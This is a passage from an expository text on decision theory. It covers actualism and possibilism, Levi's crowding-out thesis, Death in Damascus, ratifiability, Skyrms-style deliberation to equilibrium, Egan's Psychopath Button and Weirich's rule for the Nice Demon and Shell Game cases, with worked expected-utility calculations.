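This reply requires Jackson and Pargetter to reject the logical principle that anyone who ought to do both A and B ought to do A, since they say that the professor ought to accept and write but ought not to accept. The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda used this principle in 1968 to argue that utilitarianism contradicts itself, and the debate about actualism grew out of the replies to him. Jackson and Pargetter explain the mismatch by distinguishing how to evaluate options from which options to compare. As *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them, the right set of options depends on the question. Someone who asks about accepting compares it with declining, whereas someone who asks about accepting and writing compares that pair of acts with other pairs.

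Like actualism, both expected utility formulas take the probability of writing into account. An actualist who isn't sure what the professor would do has a reason to prefer U. The professor's credence in "if I accepted, I would write" is 0.34, as long as he holds his character fixed when he supposes that he accepts. Possibilism doesn't need this credence, because it requires only that he is able to write. It agrees with folding back here, but folding back relies on a prediction that he will choose rationally.

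### Plans and direct control

Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, define a plan as one move for each choice point that the agent could reach by following the plan's earlier moves. The professor has three plans: decline, accept and write, or accept and not write. Huttegger and Rothfus call an agent dynamically consistent if every plan that the agent finds acceptable at the start remains acceptable at each choice point it leads to. The professor is dynamically consistent even though he doesn't carry out his plan, because he thinks at the start that accepting and writing is best, and he will still think that writing is best after he has accepted.

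The sophisticated Ulysses could give a probability of 1 to staying with the sirens, so he didn't need to choose between the formulas V and U. But the professor's later choice is uncertain, and the policy of sophisticated choice doesn't determine whether the probability of writing should be 0.58 or 0.34, so he needs one of the formulas to complete the policy.

A resolute chooser would accept and then write because that was the plan. The objection that resolute choice means choosing against one's own preference doesn't apply to the professor, since he will still prefer to write. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that defenders of resolute choice may have in mind a different kind of decision tree, in which the later points are not really free choices. But the professor's later choice is free, and he already doubts that he would keep a resolution.

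If a resolution would help him write, the causal formula can account for this. Suppose that promising the editor a date would raise the probability that he writes, if he lacks the trait, from 0.1 to 0.5. Accepting with a promise would then have a U of 0.3 · 9 + 0.7 · 5 = 6.2, and he should accept. The promise matters because of its effect on his later behaviour, so he doesn't need a separate rule about keeping to plans.

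Weirich's view that expected utility should rank only options under direct control supports this treatment. The professor can accept or decline now, but he can only write the review later. Weirich writes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory that a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is rational. With the figures above, U implies that accepting is irrational even for a professor who later writes the review and gets the best outcome, just as a bad bet is irrational even for someone who wins it.

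An agent can decide now to do something later and then fail to do it. Weirich's example is a driver who considers driving through a flooded stretch of road. Driving through may have a high expected utility because it is the quickest way, but deciding to drive through has a low one because the water may swamp the car. Similarly, the professor can decide today to write the review next month, and the value of that decision depends on the probability that he will write it.

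An act with several steps can still be a present option if deciding on it reliably produces them all. Signing one's name takes several movements, but a decision to sign is normally enough to produce them. If the professor's decision to write were that reliable, "accept and write" would be a reasonable entry in his list of present options. A theory of direct control needs a standard for how reliable a decision must be, though there may be no sharp boundary.

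Once the professor has accepted, he still rationally ought to write the review, even if he is sure he won't. Weirich notes that a decision rule should identify the rational choice even when the agent is certain of choosing irrationally.

### Predicting one's own acts

Isaac Levi also denied that a plan for later choices is a present option, but his reason was that deliberation crowds out prediction (*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, 2007). Under this thesis, the professor can still predict whether he will write. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) quotes Levi as saying that an agent at the first stage "might very well assign credal probabilities" to the choices at the second.

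Levi's thesis therefore leaves the 0.9 and 0.1 untouched, as well as the credence of 0.58 in writing conditional on accepting. It does not leave the 0.3 untouched. As Rabinowicz notes, the ban extends to every event that is probabilistically dependent on the present options, because a credence in such an event can reveal a credence in the options. In the group of 1,000, 20% of those who decline are conscientious. If the professor's credences match these proportions, then

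Cr(accept) = (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.25.

On Levi's view, the professor should have no unconditional credence that he is conscientious, only credences conditional on accepting or declining. He can't calculate U, but he can still calculate that accepting is worth 5.8. Levi concludes that cases like Newcomb's problem are not proper decision problems, and that the only tenable versions of expected utility theory are those that use credences conditional on the act.

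#### The argument from bets

Levi's main argument concerns an agent who prefers act a to act b and can also bet on which of the two they will do. Suppose a bet costs 0.95 and pays 1 if the agent does a. Doing a and taking the bet is better by 0.05 than doing a alone. The bet adds a gain at any price below 1, so the agent should be willing to pay up to 1 for it. If credences equal the prices at which an agent finds bets fair, the agent must be certain of doing a. Levi holds that an act is an option only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility, so b is no longer an option, and a rule for choosing between a and b has no use. To avoid this result, he denies that the agent should have credences about a and b.

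Rabinowicz objects that the argument gives the bet's value only in combination with the act a. Someone who doubts they will do a after taking the bet may reasonably refuse to pay 0.95 for it. He compares this person to a motorist behind a slow vehicle who is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if they may fail to change lanes. The professor has the same difficulty over a longer period, because accepting is good if the professor then writes, but may be bad otherwise.

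Levi answers that the agent can't have such doubts. By hypothesis, taking the bet and doing a is one of the agent's options, and agents are sure they will carry out any option they choose. This answer is reasonable for acts that the agent chooses together. It would not help the professor, because he can't choose to write when he chooses to accept.

Bets are a poor measure of credences about later acts too. If someone offered the professor a large bet that he would write, he would have a new motive to write, and his credence in writing would rise. Rabinowicz uses this to criticize another argument against credences in one's own acts, which starts from the fact that offering a bet on an act can change how likely the act is. That argument would also rule out predictions about later acts, which Levi wants to allow. One could suppose that the agent forgets the bet before the later choice, so it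 doesn't affect his motives, but Rabinowicz prefers to conclude that credences and betting prices don't always match.

#### Whether such credences are useful

Levi says that credences in one's own options are useless for deliberation, not that they are incoherent in themselves. Spohn argued likewise that people choose the act they like most, however probable it is. Rabinowicz replies that uselessness would be no reason to give these credences up. The professor may have estimated last week how likely he was to accept, and he has not lost his evidence just because the invitation has arrived. The credences may also save time, since there is little point in thinking hard about an unattractive option that one will probably not take.

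Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, argues that causal decision theory doesn't force agents to predict their own acts. U(accept) does require a credence in the trait, but not in accepting. But if the professor's credence in the trait is 0.3, and 0.6 conditional on accepting, his credence in accepting can't be above 0.5. So Levi can fairly say that the conflict between V and U involves some prediction of the present act. Joyce also argues that agents need to be able to form beliefs about their own acts while they deliberate.

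In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), Joyce adds that agents who regard themselves as free need not base their beliefs about immediately available acts on their past record, because such a belief is so closely connected with the causes of the act that it can supply its own evidence. Similarly, *Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues that a decision gives people a view of their future that rests on their reasons for acting instead of evidence about what is likely. In its example, neuroscientists tell a volunteer with a chip in their brain that the volunteer will go for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer can then predict the walk without having decided to take it.

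The professor can use this freedom when he accepts, but he can't use it to make himself confident that he will write the review. His present decision is only loosely connected with what he will do next month, so his record of missed deadlines is still evidence about whether he will write it.

Liu and Price think Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words, because they use "belief", "intention" and "prediction" differently. Others see a real dispute. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects many of the main arguments for Levi's thesis and suggests several theoretical uses for credences in one's own options.

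Rabinowicz gives one such use, which is to explain how deliberation can affect itself. As the professor leans towards accepting, his credence in accepting rises, and with it his credence that he is conscientious. If his credence in accepting is c, then

U(accept) = 2.6 + 3.2c.

At the original c of 0.25, accepting has a U of 3.4, and declining is better. Accepting is better when c is above 0.75. Accepting has a U of 5.8 if the professor is sure he will accept and 2.6 if he is sure he will decline, so either way he has reason to do what he expects to do.

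## Death in Damascus: a choice that changes its own expected utility

In Death in Damascus, an option loses expected utility as the agent grows more confident of choosing it. This is the reverse of the professor's case, where accepting the review gains expected utility as he grows more confident that he will accept. Gibbard and Harper introduced Death in Damascus in the 1978 paper that set out the difference between V and U.

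A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by supposing that the man knows how Death works. Death uses an appointment book, which is filled in weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions of where people will be. A person dies if and only if the book names the city they are in. The man can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. His choice does not affect the book's entry for him, but it is strong evidence of what that entry is.

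### Expected utility as a function of the forecast

Suppose that living is worth 100 and dying 0, and that the man's credence that the book is right is 0.9 whichever city he chooses. Let c be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the book names Aleppo is then 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.1 + 0.8c. He survives in either city if the book names the other one, so

U(Aleppo) = 100 · (0.9 − 0.8c) = 90 − 80c

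U(Damascus) = 100 · (0.1 + 0.8c) = 10 + 80c.

| Credence in going to Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 70 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 |

Whether the man expects to stay or to go, he should do the other. In Newcomb's problem, a change in the agent's forecast moves both values of U by the same amount, but here it raises one and lowers the other. V, by contrast, is 10 for each city whatever c is, because the man's credence that he will survive is 0.1 conditional on either choice.

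### Ratifiable options

Jeffrey proposed that people should choose for the person they expect to be once they have chosen. He called an option ratifiable if, supposing one has finally decided on it, carrying it out is at least as good as carrying out any alternative. He hoped that this test would let evidential decision theory recommend two boxes. Someone who has decided on one box expects the million to be there and would then do better to take both, so taking one box is not ratifiable.

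Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the causal version. Let U(B || A) be the causal expected utility that the agent expects to assign to B after irrevocably deciding on A. Then A is ratifiable if

U(A || A) ≥ U(B || A) for every alternative B.

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing passes and one-boxing fails, because two-boxing has the higher U whichever option the agent has decided on. In Death in Damascus, both options fail. A man who has decided to go to Aleppo values going at 10 and staying at 90, while a man who has decided to stay values staying at 10 and going at 90.

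Other problems have more than one ratifiable option, which raises the question of how to choose among them. When no option is ratifiable, a rule that forbids all unratifiable options forbids every option. Joyce distinguishes this strong rule from a weaker one, which forbids an option that the agent would regret choosing, but only when there is an alternative they would not regret. The weak rule permits both cities, so it doesn't help the man choose. Gibbard and Harper thought that the instability was a peculiarity of the case, not a flaw in causal decision theory.

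### Tossing a coin

The man might let a coin decide. Suppose the predictor could foresee that he would toss a coin but not how it would land, and that the book is then equally likely to name either city. The toss gives him an even chance of survival, so it is worth 50. Once he decides to toss, each city is also worth 50, so he has no reason to change his mind. William Harper pointed out in 1986 that this option is ratifiable although neither city is. Game theorists call such an option mixed because it assigns a probability to each of the ordinary, or pure, options.

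Joyce considers mixed options "no panacea". The toss is ratifiable only because the man thinks both entries equally likely once he has settled on it. Suppose the book names Damascus for 70% of the people who toss coins. After settling on the toss, he would value Aleppo at 70, Damascus at 30 and the toss at 50, so he would do better to go straight to Aleppo. Joyce also notes that people can often ignore the result of the toss.

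Randomizing could also carry a penalty. Weirich imagined in 1985 that Death would know if the man used a coin and would interrupt his appointments to find him wherever he was, making the toss worth 0. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, objects that such penalties restrict the agent's options from outside, but also warns against "solving" a decision problem by adding options to it. Without a coin, the man would still have to choose between the two cities.

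### Deliberating to equilibrium

Skyrms's model of deliberation, which he also applied to V in cases like the smoking gene, suggests another answer. The agent computes U for each option from their current credences, then works out the value of the status quo, which is the average of the options' U values weighted by the agent's credence that they will choose each one. They raise their credence only in options that are better than the status quo, adjust their credences about the states to match, and repeat the process. They are in equilibrium when no option is better than the status quo.

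In 1984 Reed Richter made the case asymmetric by adding a reason not to travel. Suppose that staying in Damascus saves the price of a camel, which is worth 10 to the man whether he lives or dies. U(Aleppo) is still 90 − 80c, but U(Damascus) is now 20 + 80c. If c starts at 0.2, Aleppo is initially worth 74, Damascus 36, and the status quo 0.2 · 74 + 0.8 · 36 = 43.6.

One rule that Joyce mentions multiplies the credence in each option by its U and divides by the value of the status quo. The new c is therefore 0.2 · 74 / 43.6, or about 0.34. Repeating the calculation gives:

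| Round | Credence in going to Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 74.0 | 36.0 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 62.8 | 47.2 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 55.7 | 54.3 |
| Equilibrium | 0.4375 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

The man ends up slightly more inclined to stay than to go, but he no longer thinks either option better. He reaches this point because he adjusts in small steps. If he became 90% confident of whichever city was better at the time, c would jump from 0.2 to 0.9, then to 0.1, then back to 0.9, and he would never settle. Armendt notes that deliberation in separate rounds can oscillate like this, but that it is sure to converge under plausible conditions, such as adjustments that shrink over time.

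V is higher for Damascus in this version, 20 to 10, because Death will probably find the man either way and staying saves the camel. Someone who finds that reasoning compelling will not be satisfied with a tie. *Cheating Death in Damascus* regards the usual solutions to such problems as unstable, and uses the problems to argue for a new theory, functional decision theory, over both evidential and causal decision theory.

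Deliberation can also lead away from a ratifiable option. In an example from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the agent takes one of three boxes. The transparent box always contains £100, and the contents of the other two depend on what a demon has predicted:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | 120 | 90 | 100 |
| Take green | 130 | 70 | 100 |
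| Take transparent | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Taking the transparent box is ratifiable, since all three boxes are worth 100 to someone who has decided on it. But if the agent trusts the demon completely and begins with equal credences in the three choices, red has the highest U, at about 103. As the agent leans towards red, green also becomes more attractive. Under Skyrms's rule, the agent ends with a credence of 2/3 in taking red, 1/3 in taking green and zero in taking the transparent box. The red and green boxes are then worth 110 each.

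Frank Arntzenius argued in 2008 that a rational person must always be in equilibrium. On his view, the rounds of deliberation only help us see that an equilibrium exists, because an ideally rational person would have the right credences from the start. He also held that rational people should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions. He therefore treated the final credences as a mixed option that the agent can carry out, which in the asymmetric case means going to Aleppo with probability 0.4375.

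### The Psychopath Button

Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, presents a case in which one of the two unratifiable options seems clearly wrong. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would rather live among them than die. He is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, though pressing it would not make him one.

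Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, uses these payoffs:

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −100 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95 conditional on pressing and 0.05 conditional on not pressing. If his credence that he will press is c, his overall credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05 + 0.9c, and

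U(press) = 10 − 110 · (0.05 + 0.9c) = 4.5 − 99c.

Not pressing always has a U of 0. Suppose Paul is 99% sure he won't press, so c is 0.01. Pressing then has a U of about 3.5 and is the better option. But the U of pressing falls to −94.5 if he decides to press and rises to 4.5 if he decides not to, so neither option is ratifiable.

Egan judges that pressing is irrational, and reports that nearly everyone agrees. He thinks it is generally irrational to choose the option "that you confidently expect will cause the worse outcome". He thinks causal decision theory recommends pressing because it holds fixed the agent's initial views about what each act would cause. He still rejects V because of cases like the smoking gene, and says he has no other theory to offer.

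### Which credences Paul should use

Joyce replies that causal decision theory does not require agents to act on their initial credences. Under the theory, they should evaluate their options by U at every moment, but act on an evaluation only if it meets two conditions. It must take account of all the available evidence about what their acts would cause, and it must be consistent with their being highly confident that they will choose an option with maximal U.

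Paul's initial evaluation meets neither condition. He can see that he prefers pressing, which is evidence that he will press and therefore that he is a psychopath, but he has not yet used this evidence. He is also 99% sure that he will choose the option with the lower U. Pressing is better only while c is below 1/22 (about 0.045), so the argument for pressing works only for an agent who expects to choose irrationally.

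As Paul takes account of his preference, c rises. When c reaches 0.03, the U of pressing is about 1.5. When c reaches 1/22, the U of pressing is 0, the same as that of not pressing, and his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11. Joyce's second condition is now easy to meet, because both options have maximal U and Paul can be certain of choosing rationally. If only one option were rational, this certainty would reduce his credence in the other to 0, but here it doesn't reduce his credence in either to 0. Joyce concludes that Paul may do either.

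Joyce works out the details of another of Egan's cases, in which a brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot at a rival but also makes them miss. In Joyce's version, 30% of people have the lesion, and 70% of them shoot. Only 10% of people without the lesion shoot, and they always hit. Hitting is worth 10, missing −10 and not shooting 0. At first, the agent's credence that she will shoot is 0.28, and shooting has a U of 4. The two options tie when her credence that she has the lesion reaches 0.5.

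How confident she is of shooting by then depends on what she holds fixed as she deliberates. If she keeps her credence in the lesion at 0.75 given that she shoots and 0.125 given that she doesn't, she reaches equilibrium with a credence of 0.6 in shooting. If she instead keeps her credence in shooting at 0.7 given the lesion and 0.1 without it, she reaches equilibrium with a credence of 0.4 in shooting. Joyce leans towards the second method, which treats her choice as partly an effect of the lesion, but has no decisive argument for it. The two options are equally good at either equilibrium, so the choice of method affects how likely she thinks she is to shoot, but not whether shooting is permissible.

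Armendt agrees that Egan has misread the theory, but regards Joyce's conditions as additions to it. He thinks an agent should act on the credences they have when deliberation ends, even if they have not reached equilibrium. Deliberation takes time, and someone who has to stop early may rationally choose the option with the highest U at that moment, which could be pressing the button. Working out the exact equilibrium is also hard in all but the simplest cases. His practical advice to an agent who recognizes this kind of problem is to "just pick".

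Neither reply supports Egan's verdict that Paul must not press. Armendt suspects that people share Egan's intuition because they stop deliberating after one step. They notice that someone about to press is probably a psychopath, but not that someone about to refrain probably isn't one and would do better to press. This explains why refraining looks better at one stage, but not why so few people feel any pull back towards pressing.

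The sizes of the possible regrets may be part of the reason. If Paul has decided to refrain, he would prefer pressing by only 4.5, but if he has decided to press, he would prefer refraining by 94.5. A causal decision theorist can answer that the danger already has its proper weight in U, since at equilibrium a 1/11 credence in losing 100 exactly balances a 10/11 credence in gaining 10. According to Armendt, Joyce suggested that aversion to losses might explain the intuition.

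Others have defended causal decision theory by comparing the case with Newcomb's problem. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb cases don't refute the theory, Egan's don't either. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also appeals to what the theory's supporters already accept about Newcomb's problem. An important difference between the two problems is that two-boxing is ratifiable and pressing is not.

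### The value of a mixed decision

Plommer objects to how Arntzenius calculates the value of a mixed option. Arntzenius averages the U of the pure options, weighted by the probability of each. Both of Paul's options are worth 0 at equilibrium, so pressing with probability 1/22 would also be worth 0.

Suppose an animal shelter has tossed a fair coin to decide whether to send someone two cats or two dogs, named Tom and Tim. The owner must bet $100 that Tim is a dog if Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom is a dog. Either bet would be fair by itself, so the average of their values is 0. But the owner is certain to lose, because the coin toss determines both which bet they make and which bet would win.

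Paul's mixed decision has the same defect if pressing is still evidence that he is a psychopath when it results from that decision. He has a 1/22 chance of pressing, and if he does press, his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.95. The mixed decision is therefore worth 1/22 · (−94.5), or about −4.3, worse than either pure option. More generally, if Paul has settled on pressing with a probability p strictly between 0 and 1, he values that decision at −94.5p, certain refraining at 0, and certain pressing at 4.5 − 99p. Both pure options are better for every such p, so no mixed decision is ratifiable.

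Tossing a coin in Damascus fails for the same reason if the predictor foresees where the man will end up after a toss as reliably as it foresees his other choices. Tossing is then worth 10, while each city is worth 50. Plommer thinks the story requires such a predictor, since otherwise anyone with a coin would have an even chance of escaping Death. Averaging gives the right value only if the predictor can foresee the probabilities a person will use but not the result.

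Plommer answers the objection that a randomly chosen act couldn't reveal anything about Paul's mental health by arguing that this would undermine the case itself. If Paul knows his own attitudes and the result of his mixed decision is unrelated to whether he is a psychopath, then pressing is no evidence that he is one, contrary to what Egan supposed. The argument resembles the tickle defence, in which self-knowledge removes the correlation between the act and the hidden fact.

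Plommer's objection damages Arntzenius's proposal more than Joyce's. Joyce's reasons for the equilibrium credences concern evidence and don't depend on the value of mixed options, so Plommer tentatively accepts them. Plommer also accepts that Paul may press or refrain, but rejects Joyce's claim that any mixture of the two is permissible. Since Paul has no ratifiable option, pure or mixed, Plommer concludes that rationality cannot require Paul to choose one.

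When pressing and not pressing are tied in expected utility, Paul still has to pick one. If he picks pressing and expects to go through with it, he learns that he is probably a psychopath and wants to change his mind. If he has time to reconsider before he presses, this evidence is relevant and freely available, so Joyce's first condition requires him to use it. He can press on the basis of the tie only if he picks and presses at the same time.

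## The Nice Demon and the Shell Game: ranking options with two kinds of expected utility

The requirement to choose a ratifiable option doesn't help the man in Damascus, because neither city is ratifiable. It can also cause problems when ratifiable options exist. In the Nice Demon, both options are ratifiable, but one is plainly better. In the Shell Game, the only ratifiable option looks like the worst. Skyrms invented both cases in the early 1980s, and Weirich used them to argue that an agent needs two kinds of expected utility.

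### The two cases

In Weirich's versions, a predictor forecasts the agent's choice from her disposition, meaning the psychological state that will cause the choice, and sets the payoffs accordingly. The agent is certain that the forecast is right, and she cannot randomize. The payoffs in the Nice Demon are:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1 | 0 |
| Choose B | 0 | 2 |

Someone who has decided on A expects 1 from A and 0 from B, while someone who has decided on B expects 2 from B and 0 from A. Both options are therefore ratifiable, but Weirich judges that only B is rational.

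Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, tells the Shell Game as a story about money. The agent picks one of three shells and keeps what is under it. In dollars, the payoffs are:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose B | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Choose C | 0 | 100 | 20 |

An agent who settles on A is sure that the other shells are empty. If she settles on B, she expects to find $10 there but believes that $100 is under C. If she settles on C, she expects to find $20 there but believes that $200 is under B. Only A, which pays 10 cents, is therefore ratifiable, but Weirich thinks she should choose C.

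Weirich's agent need not be certain that she will choose rationally, so she may expect to make the worse choice in the Nice Demon. If p is her credence that she will choose A, then

U(A) = p

U(B) = 2(1 − p).

A has the higher U when p is above 2/3. An agent who deliberates gradually, as in Skyrms's model, would then become more and more confident that she will choose A, even though she could have settled on B and received twice as much.

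### Harper's rule

Harper recommends choosing an option with the highest U among the ratifiable ones. As Weirich interprets this, the agent first discards every unratifiable option and then compares the rest using her credences at the last moment of deliberation. Harper discards unratifiable options first because committing to one gives the agent evidence that the commitment is irrational.

This can mean rejecting the option that has the highest U at the time. In the Shell Game, B or C has a higher U than A unless the agent's credence that the predictor forecast A is above about 0.9986. But Harper doesn't conclude that she should settle for 10 cents, because he lets her choose a mixed option. Suppose she takes B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, and that her credences about the forecast match these probabilities. Then

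U(B) = 2/3 · 10 + 1/3 · 200 = 73.3

U(C) = 2/3 · 100 + 1/3 · 20 = 73.3.

The mixture is also worth 73.3, so she has no reason to abandon it. It is ratifiable, and it has a higher U than A unless she is almost certain that the predictor forecast A.

Weirich's first objection is that credences at the last moment of deliberation are out of date once the agent decides. Suppose she is 90% sure that she will choose A in the Nice Demon. Harper's rule then recommends A, by 0.9 to 0.2. But if she decided on B, she would learn that the predictor had forecast B, and she would expect to receive 2. Harper's rule does not use this information, so it recommends the worse option because she has a low opinion of her own rationality. If she were certain of choosing rationally, and knew that only B was rational, p would be 0 and Harper's rule would recommend B.

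The objection depends on Weirich's assumption that thought takes no time. He allows that recommending A may be plausible for people who need time to think, because their decisions may have to fit the evidence they had slightly earlier. For his ideal agent, even Skyrms's starting point in the Shell Game, a credence of 1/3 in each shell, would reveal an irrational tendency to choose A or B.

Weirich's other objection is that Harper's rule needs mixed options. Without them, it recommends the 10 cents in the Shell Game and makes no recommendation in Death in Damascus. Harper calls cases with no ratifiable option "genuinely pathological" and accepts that the theory recommends nothing in them. Weirich thinks that some choices in these cases are clearly better than others, and that a general rule should identify them.

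Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, shows how much Harper's approach requires. He proves that, with finitely many pure options and states, some pure or mixed option is ratifiable if randomizing doesn't itself reduce utility and provides no evidence beyond what the pure options provide. Halpern doesn't regard violations of the first condition as pathological, since randomizing takes mental effort.

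The condition about evidence can fail too. In one of his examples, a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, he expects the agent not to choose, but puts it in the red box if he expects her to randomize. An agent who has settled on randomizing would do better to take the red box, and one who has settled on either box would do better to take the other. She therefore has no ratifiable option, even though randomizing is free.

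### Consequences and whole lives

Weirich begins by asking which choice would be optimal if the agent had no uncertainty. One answer, which he calls consequentialism, is to hold the past fixed and pick the option with the best results. If the demon has predicted A, that option is A. But the demon predicted A because the agent was disposed to choose it, and that disposition is no better than the choice. The choice and the disposition each look optimal only if we take the other for granted.

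The alternative, which he calls holism, evaluates an option together with the past that would have gone with it. To suppose that the agent chooses B, one goes back to a time before her disposition formed, supposes that she became disposed to choose B, and works forward. The demon then predicts B, and she gets 2. This method ranks B above A, but it also ranks one-boxing above two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, by $1,000,000 to $1,000. Holism therefore gives too little weight to what the choice causes.

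Weirich gives priority to consequences but judges each option's consequences against the past that would go with that option. Among the options that survive this test, he picks the one that belongs to the best whole life. Under uncertainty, this requires two quantities. The first is the causal expected utility of an option Y on the supposition that the agent chooses X:

U(Y || X) = Σ Cr_X(Y □→ S) · u_X(Y, S).

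The subscripts indicate the credences and utilities the agent has when she supposes X and the past that would go with it. The conditional "if she did Y, S would hold" keeps that past fixed. In the Shell Game, U(C || B) is 100 because someone who decides on B should think that C hides $100.

The other quantity, written L here for "life", is the expected utility of an option together with the past it would indicate:

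L(X) = Σ Cr(X ⇒ S) · u(X, S).

"X ⇒ S" is a back-tracking conditional, which allows the past to differ. If the predictor is certain to be right, L(X) is what X pays when the predictor has forecast X. In the Shell Game, L is 0.10 for A, 10 for B and 20 for C.

### Unopposed options

If Weirich required every option to be ratifiable, his rule would fail in Death in Damascus, just as Harper's does when no coin is available. He therefore uses a weaker test. Someone who has decided on Damascus can object that Aleppo would be better, but if she switched for this reason, the same reasoning would send her back to Damascus. Weirich regards such an objection as futile and sets it aside.

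To make this exact, he defines a path from Y to X as a series of options that starts with Y and ends with X. Each option in the series must be at least as good as the one before it, by the lights of someone who has decided on the one before. In symbols, if the series moves from P to Q, then U(Q || P) ≥ U(P || P). An option Y opposes X if

- U(Y || X) > U(X || X), and
- there is no path from Y back to X.

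An option is unopposed if no option opposes it. Every ratifiable option is unopposed, because nothing looks better to someone who has decided on it. An unratifiable option can also be unopposed if every option that looks better leads back to it.

Weirich proves that every problem with a finite number of options has at least one unopposed option. If an option O₁ is opposed, some option O₂ opposes it. If O₂ is also opposed, some option O₃ opposes it, and so on. No option can appear twice in this series. If O₃ were O₁, for example, there would be a path from O₃ back to O₂, because O₂ looks better than O₁ to someone who has decided on O₁, and so O₃ could not oppose O₂. The same reasoning rules out a return to any earlier option, since the series itself provides a path from that option to the latest one. Because there are only finitely many options and none repeats, the series must end at an option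 that nothing opposes.

The proof doesn't extend to infinite problems. If an agent can name any whole number and receive that many dollars, each number is opposed by the next, and the series never ends.

Weirich's rule is to choose an unopposed option with the highest L. *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Weirich 1988) presents this approach as a step outside pure causal decision theory.

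### What the rule recommends

In the Nice Demon, both options are ratifiable and so unopposed. L is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the agent should choose B, no matter how confident she was beforehand that she would choose A.

In the Shell Game, A is unopposed because it is ratifiable. If the agent has decided on either B or C, the other looks better. Each leads back to the other, so both are also unopposed. C has the highest L, at 20, so the agent should choose it.

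For Death in Damascus, Harper suggests a version in which dying is worth −100, surviving is worth 0, and staying in Damascus adds 5 because the man can visit his mother. If Death's prediction is certain to be right, then:

| | Decided on Damascus | Decided on Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| U of Damascus | −95 | 5 |
| U of Aleppo | 0 | −100 |

Neither city is ratifiable, but each leads back to the other, so neither opposes the other. L is −95 for Damascus and −100 for Aleppo, so the man should stay in Damascus and see his mother. Harper would have him toss a coin instead, which is worth −47.5 whichever city Death has chosen, as long as Death can't predict how the coin will land.

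Harper also discusses a case of Reed Richter's that makes the need for a recommendation more pressing. Two partners each choose A or B, and each expects the other to make the same choice. Each receives 10 if both choose A, loses 1,000 if both choose B, and receives 100 if their choices differ. Someone who has decided on either option therefore expects to do better by switching, so neither option is ratifiable. Weirich's rule recommends A, which it scores at 10, against −1,000 for B. Harper recommends choosing A with a probability of about 0.924, which has an expected value of 16.8 if the partner independently does the same. That is more than 10, but partners who can't randomize still have an obvious reason to avoid B.

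The rule may also explain why people think Paul should not press the button that kills all psychopaths. Each of his options leads back to the other, so both are unopposed. If supposing that Paul presses includes supposing that he is probably a psychopath, L is −94.5 for pressing and 0 for refraining. The rule then agrees with Egan that Paul should refrain, a verdict Joyce and Armendt could not reach. But psychopathy is a cause of Paul's disposition, whereas a prediction is an effect of it, so it isn't obvious that the supposition should extend to psychopathy. Weirich has no general theory of which parts of the past to set aside, and he discusses only cases where he thinks the answer is fairly clear.

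### Any ratifiable option, or only the best

Later causal decision theorists have kept ratifiability as a strict requirement but disagreed about what to add to it. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz distinguishes two positions. Permissive causal theory allows any ratifiable option. Best-equilibrium causal theory allows only the ratifiable option with the highest causal expected utility conditional on being chosen. In the Nice Demon, the permissive theory allows both A and B, while the best-equilibrium theory requires B.

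The theories can also disagree when an option is ratifiable only because of a tie. In one of Schwarz's cases, an agent has pressed one button and can now press a second. If the predictor foresaw that she would press both, pressing the second pays $10 and not pressing it pays nothing. If he foresaw that she would press only the first, she gets $12 whatever she does now. Both options are ratifiable. Not pressing is ratifiable because an agent who has decided not to press has nothing to gain by changing her mind. The permissive theory allows either option, but the best-equilibrium theory requires her not to press, even though pressing both buttons was the only ratifiable plan at the start.

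A defender of the permissive theory can say that an agent who takes A in the Nice Demon makes no mistake. She gets 1, and B would have given her nothing. She could have had 2 only if the demon had predicted differently, which was not up to her. But Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, observes that agents who go straight to the best equilibrium generally do better than those who deliberate gradually. He also sees a difficulty, which is that agents in Skyrms's model change their credences in response to evidence, whereas the leap to the best equilibrium seems to be a different kind of change. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* nevertheless favours the best-equilibrium theory.

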